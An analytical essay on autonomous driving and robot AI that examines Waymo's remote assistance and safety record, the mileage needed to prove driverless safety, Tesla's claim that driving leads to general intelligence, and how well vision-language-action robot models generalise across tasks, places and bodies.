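Brooks's estimate that a car gets help every few miles is possible only if each agent on duty answers a request about every half-minute, day and night. Confirming that a traffic light is dark may take just a few seconds, so that pace is possible. But a centre running so close to its limit would fall behind every evening, when demand rises, and not just in a power cut. If each request took two minutes and agents were busy half the time, a car would get help about once in 23 miles. The true figure is probably nearer to that than to Brooks's estimate, and his "every couple of minutes" can't describe Waymo's fleet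 in 2026 unless each answer took only seconds. The 70 agents don't include the people who answer passengers' calls or go out to shut doors.

One request every 23 miles would still be a lot. That comes to over 170,000 requests a week, and few human taxi drivers need to call anyone for advice once a day.

Waymo and Tesla differ in how much control they give remote staff. Waymo says its agents only give advice, which the car may reject. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's American response team, which deals with crashes, could move a stopped car. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

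Human advice can also cause a car to make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The Markey report cites this as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The incident also shows that a person with general intelligence can misread a scene when watching remotely through cameras.

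### The safety record

Waymo's cars have a good safety record where they operate. Kusano and colleagues (2023) examined 7.14 million miles driven in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023 without a human driver, either in the car or remote. The cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers.

Later figures on Waymo's safety page divide the injury crashes by type. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 262 crashes at junctions, compared with Waymo's 10, and 66 involving pedestrians, compared with Waymo's 5. The gap was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 102 expected for human drivers and 57 for Waymo. Waymo produced both comparisons, and a company has many choices in deciding which human crashes to count. But a somewhat unfair benchmark would not reverse a fivefold difference.

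A self-driving car can be much safer than a human driver and still try three times to squeeze past a lorry. Many crashes have simple causes, such as a drunk or distracted driver, and a machine avoids those without understanding deliveries. When Waymo's cars don't understand a situation, they often get stuck or behave oddly. Smith's examples of odd behaviour include failing to stop for school buses, hitting and killing two pets, and failing to detect a stowaway in a car's boot.

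Tesla's record is much shorter. According to Brooks, Tesla started in Austin with about 30 cars and had reported at least seven accidents by October 2025, even with attendants on board. A year later, Tesla announced "nearly 2 million cumulative unsupervised miles" and eightfold growth in the quarter, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat.

Given this figure, Brooks was probably wrong to say in the summer of 2026 that all of Tesla's taxis had a human driver inside or in a chase car right behind. He could still be right if Tesla counts a taxi with a chase car as "unsupervised", a word its post doesn't define. Even if he was wrong about all of them, he may have been right about most of the taxis on the road, because trips with no driver aboard or behind were still very rare when he wrote. If the running total grew eightfold between July and September, it was about 250,000 miles at the end of June,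 which Waymo's fleet drives in less than half a day.

### How many miles would prove it

Neither company could show by mileage alone that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers until it had driven a very long way. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far. Americans die on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile is $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. A fleet with the same rate would drive $n$ miles without a death with probability $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, we need enough miles to make that probability as low as 5%:

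$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-F)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

If one death occurred in that distance, the same method would require about 435 million miles in total, and about 578 million after a second death. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles if the true rate were the same as for human drivers.

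*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites two other estimates, 5 billion miles from Volvo and 30 billion from the sensor company Mobileye. Both companies set themselves stricter targets. The paper objects that the models behind such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and offers a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. This objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which doesn't depend on the normal distribution.

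Tesla's 2 million miles are 0.7% of the distance. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about an 80% chance of driving that far without a death. If nobody died in those miles, they would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a death rate more than 130 times the human one. The headline of Kothari's later article gives a figure of 10 million "autonomous" miles for Tesla's robotaxis, which would still be under 4% of the distance even if every mile was unsupervised. The far greater distance customers have driven with FSD (Supervised) doesn't count here, because an attentive driver may have prevented crashes.

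Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by December 2025, and at four million a week it would have reached 275 million in about October 2026. Whether it passes the test depends on how many people had died by then in crashes involving its cars, including crashes that other drivers caused.

Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. By Paddock's method, a fleet that injured nobody for about 4 million miles would have shown that it was no worse than human drivers at avoiding injuries, and Kusano and colleagues needed only 7 million miles to find a large difference. When the RAND study came out, Automotive Fleet reported Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety, which was too pessimistic about injuries.

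All these calculations assume that the miles are a fair sample of the driving in question. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark covers American driving in all conditions because they were asking about fully autonomous cars. Waymo's miles come from selected cities, and in January 2026 Brooks noted that none of the ten it served or planned to serve that year regularly gets much snow. Miles driven in Phoenix provide no direct evidence of how its cars would handle a blizzard in Minnesota. A new version of the software raises a similar doubt, because a different network drove the earlier miles.

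### Driving without the limits

Waymo's record is good evidence that a car doesn't need general intelligence to drive within limits. Its cars can only drive, yet they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. They still rely on human judgement in some situations, so they are less independent than the word "driverless" suggests, but about 70 people are enough to help 3,000 cars.

The claim that driving anywhere requires general intelligence is about driving without those limits, which no company has tried. A company could still map most of the world's roads and fit lidar to every car, but it could no longer choose the driving conditions or count on a phone signal. Suppose a car is on a flooded mountain road with no signal, and a farmer waves it through a gate into a field. It would have to work out alone whether the farmer was helping, whether the field would bear its weight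 and where the track came out. People manage such situations, though they also get stuck, turn back or ask at the nearest house. A car that drives everywhere a person can would need to do about as well as people do.

A fleet that has driven enough miles might learn a response to nearly every such case and still be narrow AI. Or the car might need the kind of broad knowledge of people, weather and machines that a vision-language model learns from the internet, but not the ability to learn new skills. This would match Musk's 2021 remark about solving a large part of real-world AI. Brooks's third law suggests that the car would need something close to complete human intelligence. Marcus doesn't go that far. He blames the failures on a reliance on big data over reasoning, and says he doesn't think outliers are "a literally unsolvable problem".

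The record of driving within the cars' operating limits can't decide between these views, but knowing how often the cars ask for help would be useful. If that rate keeps falling as a company adds cities, weather and kinds of road, then experience in one place is helping the cars handle strange events in another, and fewer events remain that they can't handle. If the rate jumps with each expansion and falls only after months of fixes, Brooks's view is closer to the truth. He expects this rate to decide whether driverless taxis make money, and all seven companies refused to give it to Markey.

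## Tesla's case that driving leads to general intelligence

Even if a narrow system can drive everywhere, building one might still lead to general intelligence. Musk has suggested this since at least 2023, when he told shareholders that the AI Tesla was developing through FSD would have a huge impact, especially once Tesla had a humanoid (InsideEVs). That August he said that Tesla may have "figured out some aspects of AGI" and that its cars now had "a mind" (Electrek, *Elon Musk says Tesla cars now have a mind*). In December he wrote that "all roads lead to AGI" and that Tesla was building an "extremely compute-efficient mini AGI for FSD" (CryptoSlate, *Musk claims Tesla developing efficient ‘mini AGI’ for self-driving car future*).

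A general intelligence that can only drive is close to a contradiction. Musk may have meant a system that understands the world broadly but uses that understanding only to drive. If Tesla had such a system, putting it in a humanoid robot would be an obvious next step.

### The argument at its strongest

Musk's reasons are scattered over posts and investor calls. Together with Elluswamy's, they amount to four premises:

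- Driving teaches a network how the physical world behaves. Tesla's simulator predicts the results of a car's actions, and Elluswamy says the driving network picks up value judgements from people.
- The same technology serves Optimus. Elluswamy called a 2026 talk about the driving network *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, and the cars and robots now share a vision encoder.
- Tesla has data that its rivals lack. Its supporters, as Ekpotu describes them, point to the billions of miles its cars have recorded, along with its robotics research and its control of its own hardware.
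- Intelligence that acts on matter is a form of AGI, which Musk calls "atom-shaping". At the shareholder meeting of 3 December 2026 he spent over an hour describing Tesla's change from a carmaker into a giant of robotics and physical AI, according to 聯合新聞網's *特斯拉股東年會... 馬斯克談AI願景 避談合併案*.

This argument is stronger than Musk's critics usually acknowledge. If Moravec was right that seeing and moving are harder for machines than abstract reasoning, a company that taught a machine to see and move would have solved the harder part of building general intelligence. It could then add language and mathematics, which machines have learned faster.

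But these premises could all be true of a company that built an excellent taxi and an excellent warehouse robot, neither of which was generally intelligent. Musk's conclusion also requires that what a network learns from driving helps it with tasks unrelated to driving.

### What a car can learn about the physical world

A network trained on millions of hours of traffic must learn some physics. It has to predict that a cyclist who disappears behind a bus will come out on the other side, and that a heavy lorry will need a long distance to stop. But drivers try to avoid contact with objects, so recordings from a car contain almost nothing about the handling that most housework requires, such as how hard to grip an egg or how a wet towel moves when someone lifts it by one corner.

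*What-If World* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models, compares how well they handle cause and effect in driving scenes and in scenes of robots manipulating objects. Most models did better on driving, by up to 17.7 percentage points, which the paper attributes to driving videos being far more common on the web. One model, Cosmos-Predict2, scored 11.1 points higher on the robot scenes, probably because its training data included relevant material. How well a model handles physics therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of scene it was trained on.

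The paper also offers some support for Tesla. It concludes that the best models have partly learned physical reasoning that applies in both settings, although they still fail on most tasks. But these are general video models, so the results can't show how much a model would learn about handling objects from driving video alone.

The Chinese company Xiaomi, which also makes cars, supplements driving data with other sources. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a single world model for driving and robots. Its training data includes at least nine collections of robot recordings and first-person human video, which, according to the paper, extend the model from road interactions to "contact-rich manipulation". Their inclusion suggests that driving footage alone may not teach a network enough about contact.

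### Shared methods and different chips

The claim that Tesla can reuse its methods is the easiest to accept. Its engineers know how to train a large network from video, find rare useful moments in many recordings and test a policy in a learned simulator. They won't have to relearn this for Optimus. However, Xiaomi and NVIDIA use similar methods, so this experience may save Tesla time but doesn't give it a route to AGI that others lack.

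Two systems can share a training method without sharing knowledge. For example, the same method can train one network to play chess and another to play Go, but neither network can play the other's game. Tesla's shared vision encoder is more promising because it could let the robot use some of what the encoder learned from driving.

Musk's decision to reserve the AI5 computer for Optimus fits his apparent view that driving is the smaller problem. He had already told investors in April that AI4, which the cars will keep, had proved powerful enough to drive unsupervised much more safely than a human, according to Teslarati. AI5 will have about ten times AI4's computing power and should reach volume production in the second quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

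Musk made a similar comparison about training on a January 2025 investor call, transcribed in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025). He said a humanoid has perhaps 1,000 times as many uses as a car, but would probably need only about ten times as much training, or somewhat more. If so, each use of the robot would need on average about a hundredth of the training that each use of the car needs. That would require a great deal of transfer between the robot's own tasks, so that learning one household or factory task makes the next much easier. Musk gave no evidence for this on the call.

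Musk's opinion that a particular computer is good enough for driving is also weak evidence. In 2016 he announced that all Teslas had the hardware they needed for full self-driving, according to Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026). In April 2026 he admitted that even Hardware 3, a later computer, lacks the capacity to drive unsupervised. Its successor, AI4, may also be too weak. If so, driving is harder than he thinks, but that gives him no reason to expect Optimus to be easier.

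### Optimus Academy

Tesla's cars give it an unusual amount of driving data. On the January 2025 call, Musk said Tesla was so far ahead in "real-world AI" that he would need "a very big telescope" to see who was second. But even in driving, Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver at the time and Tesla was not, although Waymo had far fewer cars collecting data.

Musk concedes that Optimus has no equivalent to Tesla's fleet of cars. Tesla drivers pay for their own cars, and whenever they drive manually they provide examples of competent driving for training the network. Optimus has no customers yet who could provide similar examples of housework or factory work.

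The 10,000 to 20,000 robots in Tesla's planned substitute, Optimus Academy, will first learn from data about humans, then practise repeatedly in simulation and in the real world, according to 凤凰网科技. Musk expects the Fremont line to eventually make roughly 20,000 robots a week, so building the academy's robots would take at most about a week of full production. But he says output will grow slowly at first, Teslarati reports.

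The academy could produce a lot of data. If 20,000 robots practised for 16 hours a day, they would record 320,000 hours daily, about a fifth of what Tesla's 1.7 million FSD customers would record if each drove for an hour. But the robots' hours would be less useful. Many early attempts will fail, and Tesla will need a way to judge which ones went well. The robots will also practise only in kitchens that Tesla builds, while customers' cars go wherever their owners live and work.

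Other data may matter more than either. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) compared several kinds of extra training data for robots that handle objects. The most helpful were ordinary images paired with text, and written descriptions of robot recordings and of videos of people. Tesla's cars are not a special source of any of these. The results support starting the academy with human data, but a rival with enough robots could do the same without having built cars.

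### Whether driving data helps a robot

Xiaomi has tested this more directly. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on both driving and robot tasks, and claims "strong positive transfer" between the two. To separate the effects, the researchers trained the same starting model on different data and tested each version on 17 robot benchmarks and 12 driving benchmarks. In the table, "object use" includes tasks such as marking the part of a spoon that a robot should hold. Higher scores are better.

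| Training added to the starting model | Object use | Spatial understanding | Planning | Average on robot tests | Average on driving tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Driving data only | 26.3 | 56.3 | 39.3 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Robot data only | 58.9 | 61.0 | 44.6 | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.6 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in four stages | 65.6 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 63.7 | 63.4 |

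Training on driving data alone made the model worse at robot tasks. Its score for object use fell by 12.4 points, while its score for spatial understanding rose by one. This is roughly what one would expect if a network learns from driving where objects are but not how to handle them.

Driving data did help when the model also had robot data, raising the average robot score from 57.4 to 59.2, mostly because planning improved by 5.9 points. The researchers kept total training about equal, so the driving data presumably replaced some of the robot data, which makes the gain more impressive. Still, the gain is only 1.8 points, and the table gives no margin of error.

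The four-stage version did best, but its lead doesn't show how much the driving data contributed. The researchers introduced that data later, trained this version to reason in writing, and then used reinforcement learning. They report no version trained the same way on robot data alone, so the extra 4.5 points could have come entirely from the better training.

All these scores measure the model's answers, such as descriptions of a scene, choices between plans and points marked on an image, rather than whether a robot completed a task. The researchers show examples in which the model marks an orange for a robot to pick up or finds a vacuum cleaner in a dining room, but they give no success rates. They list models that output actions as future work.

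*XEmbodied* (2026) reports a related result for a model with 30 billion parameters. On a test of finding the object that an instruction refers to, the model scored 80.0% without robot data and 86.8% without driving data. Robot data was more useful for that task, as one would expect, but these scores don't show whether driving data helped.

The best evidence from actual robots comes from Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*. They trained one policy on 18 datasets from robot arms, small mobile robots and cars, then used it to control an arm in five tasks, such as taking the right object from a shelf. The policy succeeded 71% of the time on average, and they report a 20% improvement over one trained only on data from arms.

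This kind of transfer is easier to understand from the camera's point of view. A cup looks larger to a camera on a robot arm's wrist as the arm reaches down, much as a junction looks larger to a car's camera as the car approaches. Yang and colleagues used this similarity by converting "forward" for a vehicle into "down" for the arm, so the network could treat both as moving towards a target. They gave the network a picture of the target, and when they removed the picture, nearly all the benefit of the transfer disappeared.

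Most of the improvement seems to have come from the small robots rather than the cars. When the arm had to pick unfamiliar objects out of clutter, adding data from small mobile robots raised its success rate from 20% to 55%. Adding the driving data as well appears to have left it at 55%. Indoor recordings helped most and off-road recordings didn't help at all, perhaps because indoor scenes have sharper angles and objects with clearer edges. However, the driving data came from one public dataset, and Tesla has far more.

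The arm also had a gripper that could only open and close. Yang and colleagues say their framework doesn't readily extend to hands with several fingers, which Optimus has. Learning to drive might therefore help Optimus move its hand towards a cup but do little to help it pick the cup up.

Research since then has not gone much further. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, reports "early signs of unification" in two models that combine moving around with handling objects. It also mentions a model that can control machines ranging from four-legged robots to cars, but only for navigation.

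Tesla is well placed to test whether learning to drive helps a robot with other physical tasks. It could train two versions of Optimus on the same robot data, one with a vision encoder previously trained on driving data and the other with an encoder that was not, then compare how often each completes the same tasks. It does not appear to have published such a test.

### Where the general knowledge would come from

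A household robot needs knowledge such as what a colander is, why someone might want one and what "the other one" refers to in a request. Driving provides little of this knowledge, but language models already have it. xAI, the AI company Musk founded, makes the chatbot Grok and could supply such a model.

Grok's role in Optimus is unclear. Electrek reports that xAI told investors it would build the AI for the robot, but does not mention Grok or say which parts of the AI xAI would build. Tesla has its own vision encoder and training programme for Optimus, so xAI might handle language and reasoning while Tesla handles vision and movement.

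Optimus would then resemble Waymo's EMMA, which started from Gemini and learned to drive afterwards. Optimus's general knowledge would come mostly from text and images on the internet, and the fleet might mainly improve its vision. This would fit Musk's October 2025 forecast, reported by Molla, that Grok 5 had a 10% chance of becoming the first AGI. He evidently thinks a chatbot might reach general intelligence without a body.

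Tesla could still make the first AGI in humanoid form, in the sense of building a robot that runs another company's AI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told the December meeting that Tesla and SpaceX were considering a merger but had not reached agreement, according to MarketBeat. If they merged and xAI's Grok became an AGI, Musk's prediction that Tesla would make one could come true even if driving had contributed nothing.

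Acting on the physical world doesn't make a machine general. A welding robot works on metal and is as narrow as a chess program. Most published definitions of AGI don't require a body, and Musk seems to think of mind and body separately. In December he said that combining superintelligence with humanoid robots was the only path to a good future he could foresee, according to 凤凰网科技.

### Musk's forecasts

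In late 2016, Musk began promising that Teslas could drive themselves, according to Fortune (2024). His forecasts for Optimus began to slip soon after he announced the robot. In March 2022 he was talking about a possible launch in 2023 (Hetzner, 2022, *Musk wants to start selling Tesla’s A.I.-powered humanoid robot next year*). The table lists the main forecasts he gave dates for and what had happened by early December 2026.

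| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 | Brooks |
| March 2022 | Optimus possibly on the market in 2023 | Not yet on sale | Hetzner |
| April 2024 | AGI within two years | Not there with a month to go, according to Molla | Molla |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with "no one in the car" in June 2025 | Began that month, but with attendants; Tesla started running a few cars without them in January 2026, and others still had them in March | Steiner, Electrek, Ekpotu |
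| January 2025 | Unsupervised FSD in California in 2025 | Missed; taxis there still have supervising drivers | Steiner |
| January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots built in 2025 and doing useful things | No evidence of thousands at work | Steiner, Ekpotu |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Missed | Ekpotu |
| December 2025 | AGI from xAI as early as 2026 | Open until the end of the year | Molla |
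| December 2026 | Unsupervised FSD working worldwide in 2027 | Open | MarketBeat |
| December 2026 | Optimus available to customers "in about a year" | Open | Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips* |

Electrek's March 2026 statement that Musk had been wrong about AI "every single time" is roughly fair about his deadlines, but some of what he predicted about driving has since happened. Tesla now runs driverless taxis in eight cities, and the investor Gene Munster put their total at more than 10 million driverless miles by 3 December, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026). But Tesla took almost seven years after Musk's 2019 forecast to run even a few taxis without attendants. His AGI forecasts have had no such partial success, and his March 2026 claim that Tesla will make AGI has no date to check it against.

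Musk has missed deadlines, but his argument could still be good. Whether driving data helps a robot arm has to be tested by experiments like those of Yang and colleagues, and his forecasting record has no bearing on their results. When Chris Anderson challenged him about his failed promises in an April 2022 interview, Musk shrugged off the question and admitted that he wasn't always right, Fortune reported.

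His record does matter where the argument relies on his own judgement of difficulty. The missed predictions in the table were all too early, and most were about how soon a machine would act reliably in the physical world. He admitted in 2021 that he had underestimated how hard driving was. He also says that Optimus needs more training than the cars and has no comparable fleet to learn from, so there is good reason to expect his dates for the robot to slip by years too.

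Tesla's demonstrations also need independent checks. A lead engineer told a court that Tesla's 2016 self-driving video had been doctored at Musk's request, according to Fortune. In October 2026 Musk criticised rivals for showing humanoids that only run scripted routines, and promised, within one or two months, a video of Optimus doing tasks under AI control, Teslarati reports. Even an honest video would show only the attempts Tesla chose to include. Success rates on tasks chosen by outsiders, in rooms the robot had never seen, would be a much better measure of how general Optimus is.

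## How far robot control models generalise across tasks, places and bodies

Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence, an American robotics startup, publish success rates for robots doing household and factory work, including some tasks the robots had never practised. These figures are more useful than any video for judging how general a robot can be today.

When a company calls its robot "general-purpose", it may mean that the body could do many jobs, that engineers trained the control policy on many jobs, or that the robot can do jobs it wasn't trained on. A humanoid shape guarantees only a versatile body. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2, for example, can have five-fingered hands flexible enough to tie a knot, but it also needs a policy that can control them to do so.

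Training a robot on many jobs doesn't guarantee that it can do others. A policy could learn 300 chores from recordings and do them all well, but do nothing useful when asked for another. Like Chollet's imaginary program that stores the right action for each situation, it would have many skills and no way to add to them. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, describes most of today's systems as built and evaluated for a stated set of tasks, settings and machines. It similarly argues that a physical AGI would differ from them in generality rather than in doing the same tasks better.

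### How a vision-language-action model works

Most current robot models follow the design of RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. In one demonstration, described in Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she had never appeared in the robot's training recordings. The model had learned what she looks like from the internet.

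Google called RT-2 a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. To build a VLA, engineers take a vision-language model already trained on text and images from the internet and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In many of these recordings, a person controls the robot remotely.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's model of the same name in unusual detail. If someone tells a robot to put a cup in the sink, π0.7 receives the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints, and images from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds. A vision-language model with about four billion parameters processes these inputs. A smaller network, the "action expert", then uses the result to produce an action chunk, a list of the next 50 movement commands, which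 covers one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a newer chunk.

Developers have two main ways to get movements out of such a model. One is to turn movements into action tokens, which the model chooses as a chatbot chooses words. In a simple version, engineers divide an elbow's 180-degree range into 256 intervals of about 0.7 degrees and give each interval its own token. The model then has the same training objective as a driving network that imitates people, with the instruction as an extra input. Using tokens rounds off the movements, and generating them one after another takes time.

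The other way is flow matching, which trains a network to turn random numbers into a movement. Let $A$ be a recorded action chunk, written as a list of numbers, and let $\epsilon$ be a list of random numbers of the same length. For any fraction $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the blend

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

is pure noise when $\tau = 0$ and the recorded movement when $\tau = 1$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the fraction, the observations $o$ and the instruction $\ell$. It learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, $A - \epsilon$, by minimising the average squared error:

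$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\,v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o, \ell) - (A - \epsilon)\,\big\|^2\Big]$$

When the robot is working, the network has no recorded movement to blend in, so it starts from random numbers and adjusts them slightly, step by step, in the direction it predicts. π0.7 takes five steps to produce all 50 commands together.

The random start helps when there are several good ways to do a task. Suppose a bottle stands between the robot's hand and the cup, and half the recordings go around it on the left and half on the right. A network trained with the same squared error to predict the movement directly would learn the average of the two paths and knock over the bottle. With flow matching, random numbers that begin slightly to the right tend to become a path on the right.

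π0.7 combines both methods. Its vision-language part trains on action tokens, while its action expert trains by flow matching. Ai and colleagues prevent the action expert's training from changing the vision-language part, which learns more stably from tokens.

Many systems also split the work between a slow planner and a fast controller. In π0.7, a planner turns "clean the kitchen" into smaller instructions such as "open the fridge door". A separate image model can generate a picture of what the cameras should see a few seconds later, such as the gripper around the handle, which π0.7 uses as a target. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes how Google DeepMind's reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles conversation and planning, then leaves the movements to a VLA.

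When a robot's planner and controller are separate, internet knowledge helps the planner decide what to do, but web pages contain no motor commands for the controller.

### What was new to the robot

A success rate means little unless we know what the robot had practised. Closing a toolbox 93% of the time is much more impressive if the robot has never seen a toolbox than if it has closed the same one a thousand times.

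The table lists some of the main results, newest first. The developers measured all of them. The results for Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind's latest VLA, come from Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Those for its predecessor come from Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*.

| Model and date | Task | What was new to the robot | Success rate |
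|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Sort metal brackets into trays | Probably only the factory | 96% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Close a toolbox; move a hanging cup to a table; sweep rubbish into a dustpan | Unclear | 93%; 75%; 52% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July 2026 | Unscrew a light bulb; screw one in; seal a ziplock bag | Unclear | 92%; 36%; 40% |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Tasks from the training data | Little | Often over 90% |
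| π0.7, April 2026 | Various short and long tasks | The task, or the pairing of task and body | 60–80% |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Fold a shirt with two industrial arms | The pairing of task and body | 80% |

The highest figure is for a narrow job at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 took brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order the production line needed. Apptronik's chief executive said the models improved a lot during a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. The result is good evidence that a humanoid can learn a repetitive factory job, but it doesn't show that the robot could do the job at the next workstation. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

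The laboratory results show fast progress. DeepMind's earlier model never closed a toolbox or swept up rubbish, and it moved a cup only 29% of the time. DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks, so it counts as a policy for many jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* also claims that the model can complete tasks it wasn't trained on, but gives no success rate for them.

The July results show that a demonstration can leave out how often a robot fails. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the announcement of the model, gives sealing a ziplock bag as an example of the delicate actions it can perform. The robot can do this, but it failed more often than it succeeded.

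Robots can also improvise with unfamiliar objects. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) describes how researchers taught a robot to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways against the table and used it to sweep the blocks into the bowl. A household robot would need this flexibility, though a single success doesn't show how often the robot would manage it. The researchers also changed only the tool and kept the task the same.

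### New rooms, instructions and tasks

Physical Intelligence has tested its models in unfamiliar rooms since 2025. *π0.5* (2025) describes experiments conducted entirely in places absent from the training data, the most realistic of them in three real homes. In 2026, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items or cleaning up a spill. It followed many more of them correctly than π0.5 had.

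The researchers also tested whether the model followed instructions or just repeated what people usually did in similar scenes. In the training recordings of clearing a table, rubbish always went into the bin and dishes into a tub. When told to do the opposite, earlier models tended to do what the recordings showed, while π0.7 usually put the dishes in the bin. Another test was to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the training recordings only showed food going the other way. For this, π0.7 needed the pictures of what the cameras should see next, which came from an image model trained on web data.

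Entirely new tasks are harder. π0.7 could do some short ones straight away, such as scooping rice into a cooker or spinning a desk fan. But it couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just asked to, because the task has several stages and takes up to five minutes. A person then talked it through the job with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". After the researchers trained the planner on these instructions, without recording any new arm movements, the robot could do the task alone about as well as it had with a coach.

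The sweet potato test is among the best evidence that a robot policy can do more than repeat its training. It is imperfect because the training data included similar appliances, both in videos of people and in other groups' robot data. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such a large dataset makes it hard to determine which tasks are new to the model. Chatbots have the same problem, since they may have been trained on test questions that appeared on the internet.

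Another of their experiments suggests that this ability comes from variety in the training tasks. They removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks, retrained the model, and compared it with a version trained without a random 20%. The two versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied data did much worse on new tasks. If the same is true for Optimus, the robots will generalise better if Tesla's academy gives them many kinds of work than if 20,000 of them repeat a few factory jobs.

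Robot control models handle some kinds of novelty better than others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports scores for an earlier model, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions and 0.70 on new tasks, but only 0.54 when it had to adapt its movements.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that robot policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background. A person can pick up a cup just as easily if it is ten centimetres further away or on a different tablecloth. A robot model has probably seen thousands of tablecloths on the internet, but it can only learn how to move its arm to reach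 the cup from robot data.

Independent measurements of the newest models would be more convincing, but outsiders can't easily make them. DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to partners, and Physical Intelligence has a waiting list. The humanoid maker Figure has so far talked only about selling its software with its robots, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*. Researchers have built shared tests, such as *RoboDojo* (2026), which uses simulated and real robots, but they can test only the models that developers make available.

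*Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how Physical Intelligence's customers upload their own data and fine-tune a model, meaning that they train it further for their application. The company says its general models greatly reduce the data and effort this requires. That is a benefit of generality, but few customers would fine-tune a general model if it could already do their job reliably.

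### Moving a skill to another body

A robot's commands depend on its body in a way that a chatbot's answers don't depend on the computer running it. Turning the shoulder by ten degrees, for example, moves the hand much further on a long arm than on a short one.

*Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes several ways to use one model on different robot bodies. The model can output a hand position, from which conventional software calculates each robot's joint angles. Engineers can also train a separate output module for each body, or give the model a description of the body it is controlling. According to *WLA³* (2026), NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.7 outputs hand movements relative to the hand's current position and is first trained on large amounts of first-person video. This video shows how a hand moves towards a cup, for example, but contains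 no joint commands.

Some laboratories instead try to agree on standard robots, so that a model trained in one place works in another. "Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?" points out that this avoids the problem of transfer between different robots without solving it.

The most impressive transfer result so far is π0.7's shirt folding. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on small, light robots with two arms. Ai and colleagues then had the model fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, for which the company had no recordings of laundry folding. These arms are much longer and heavier and stand at the sides of the table. On the small robots, human operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms better, so it did more than copy the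 operators' motion.

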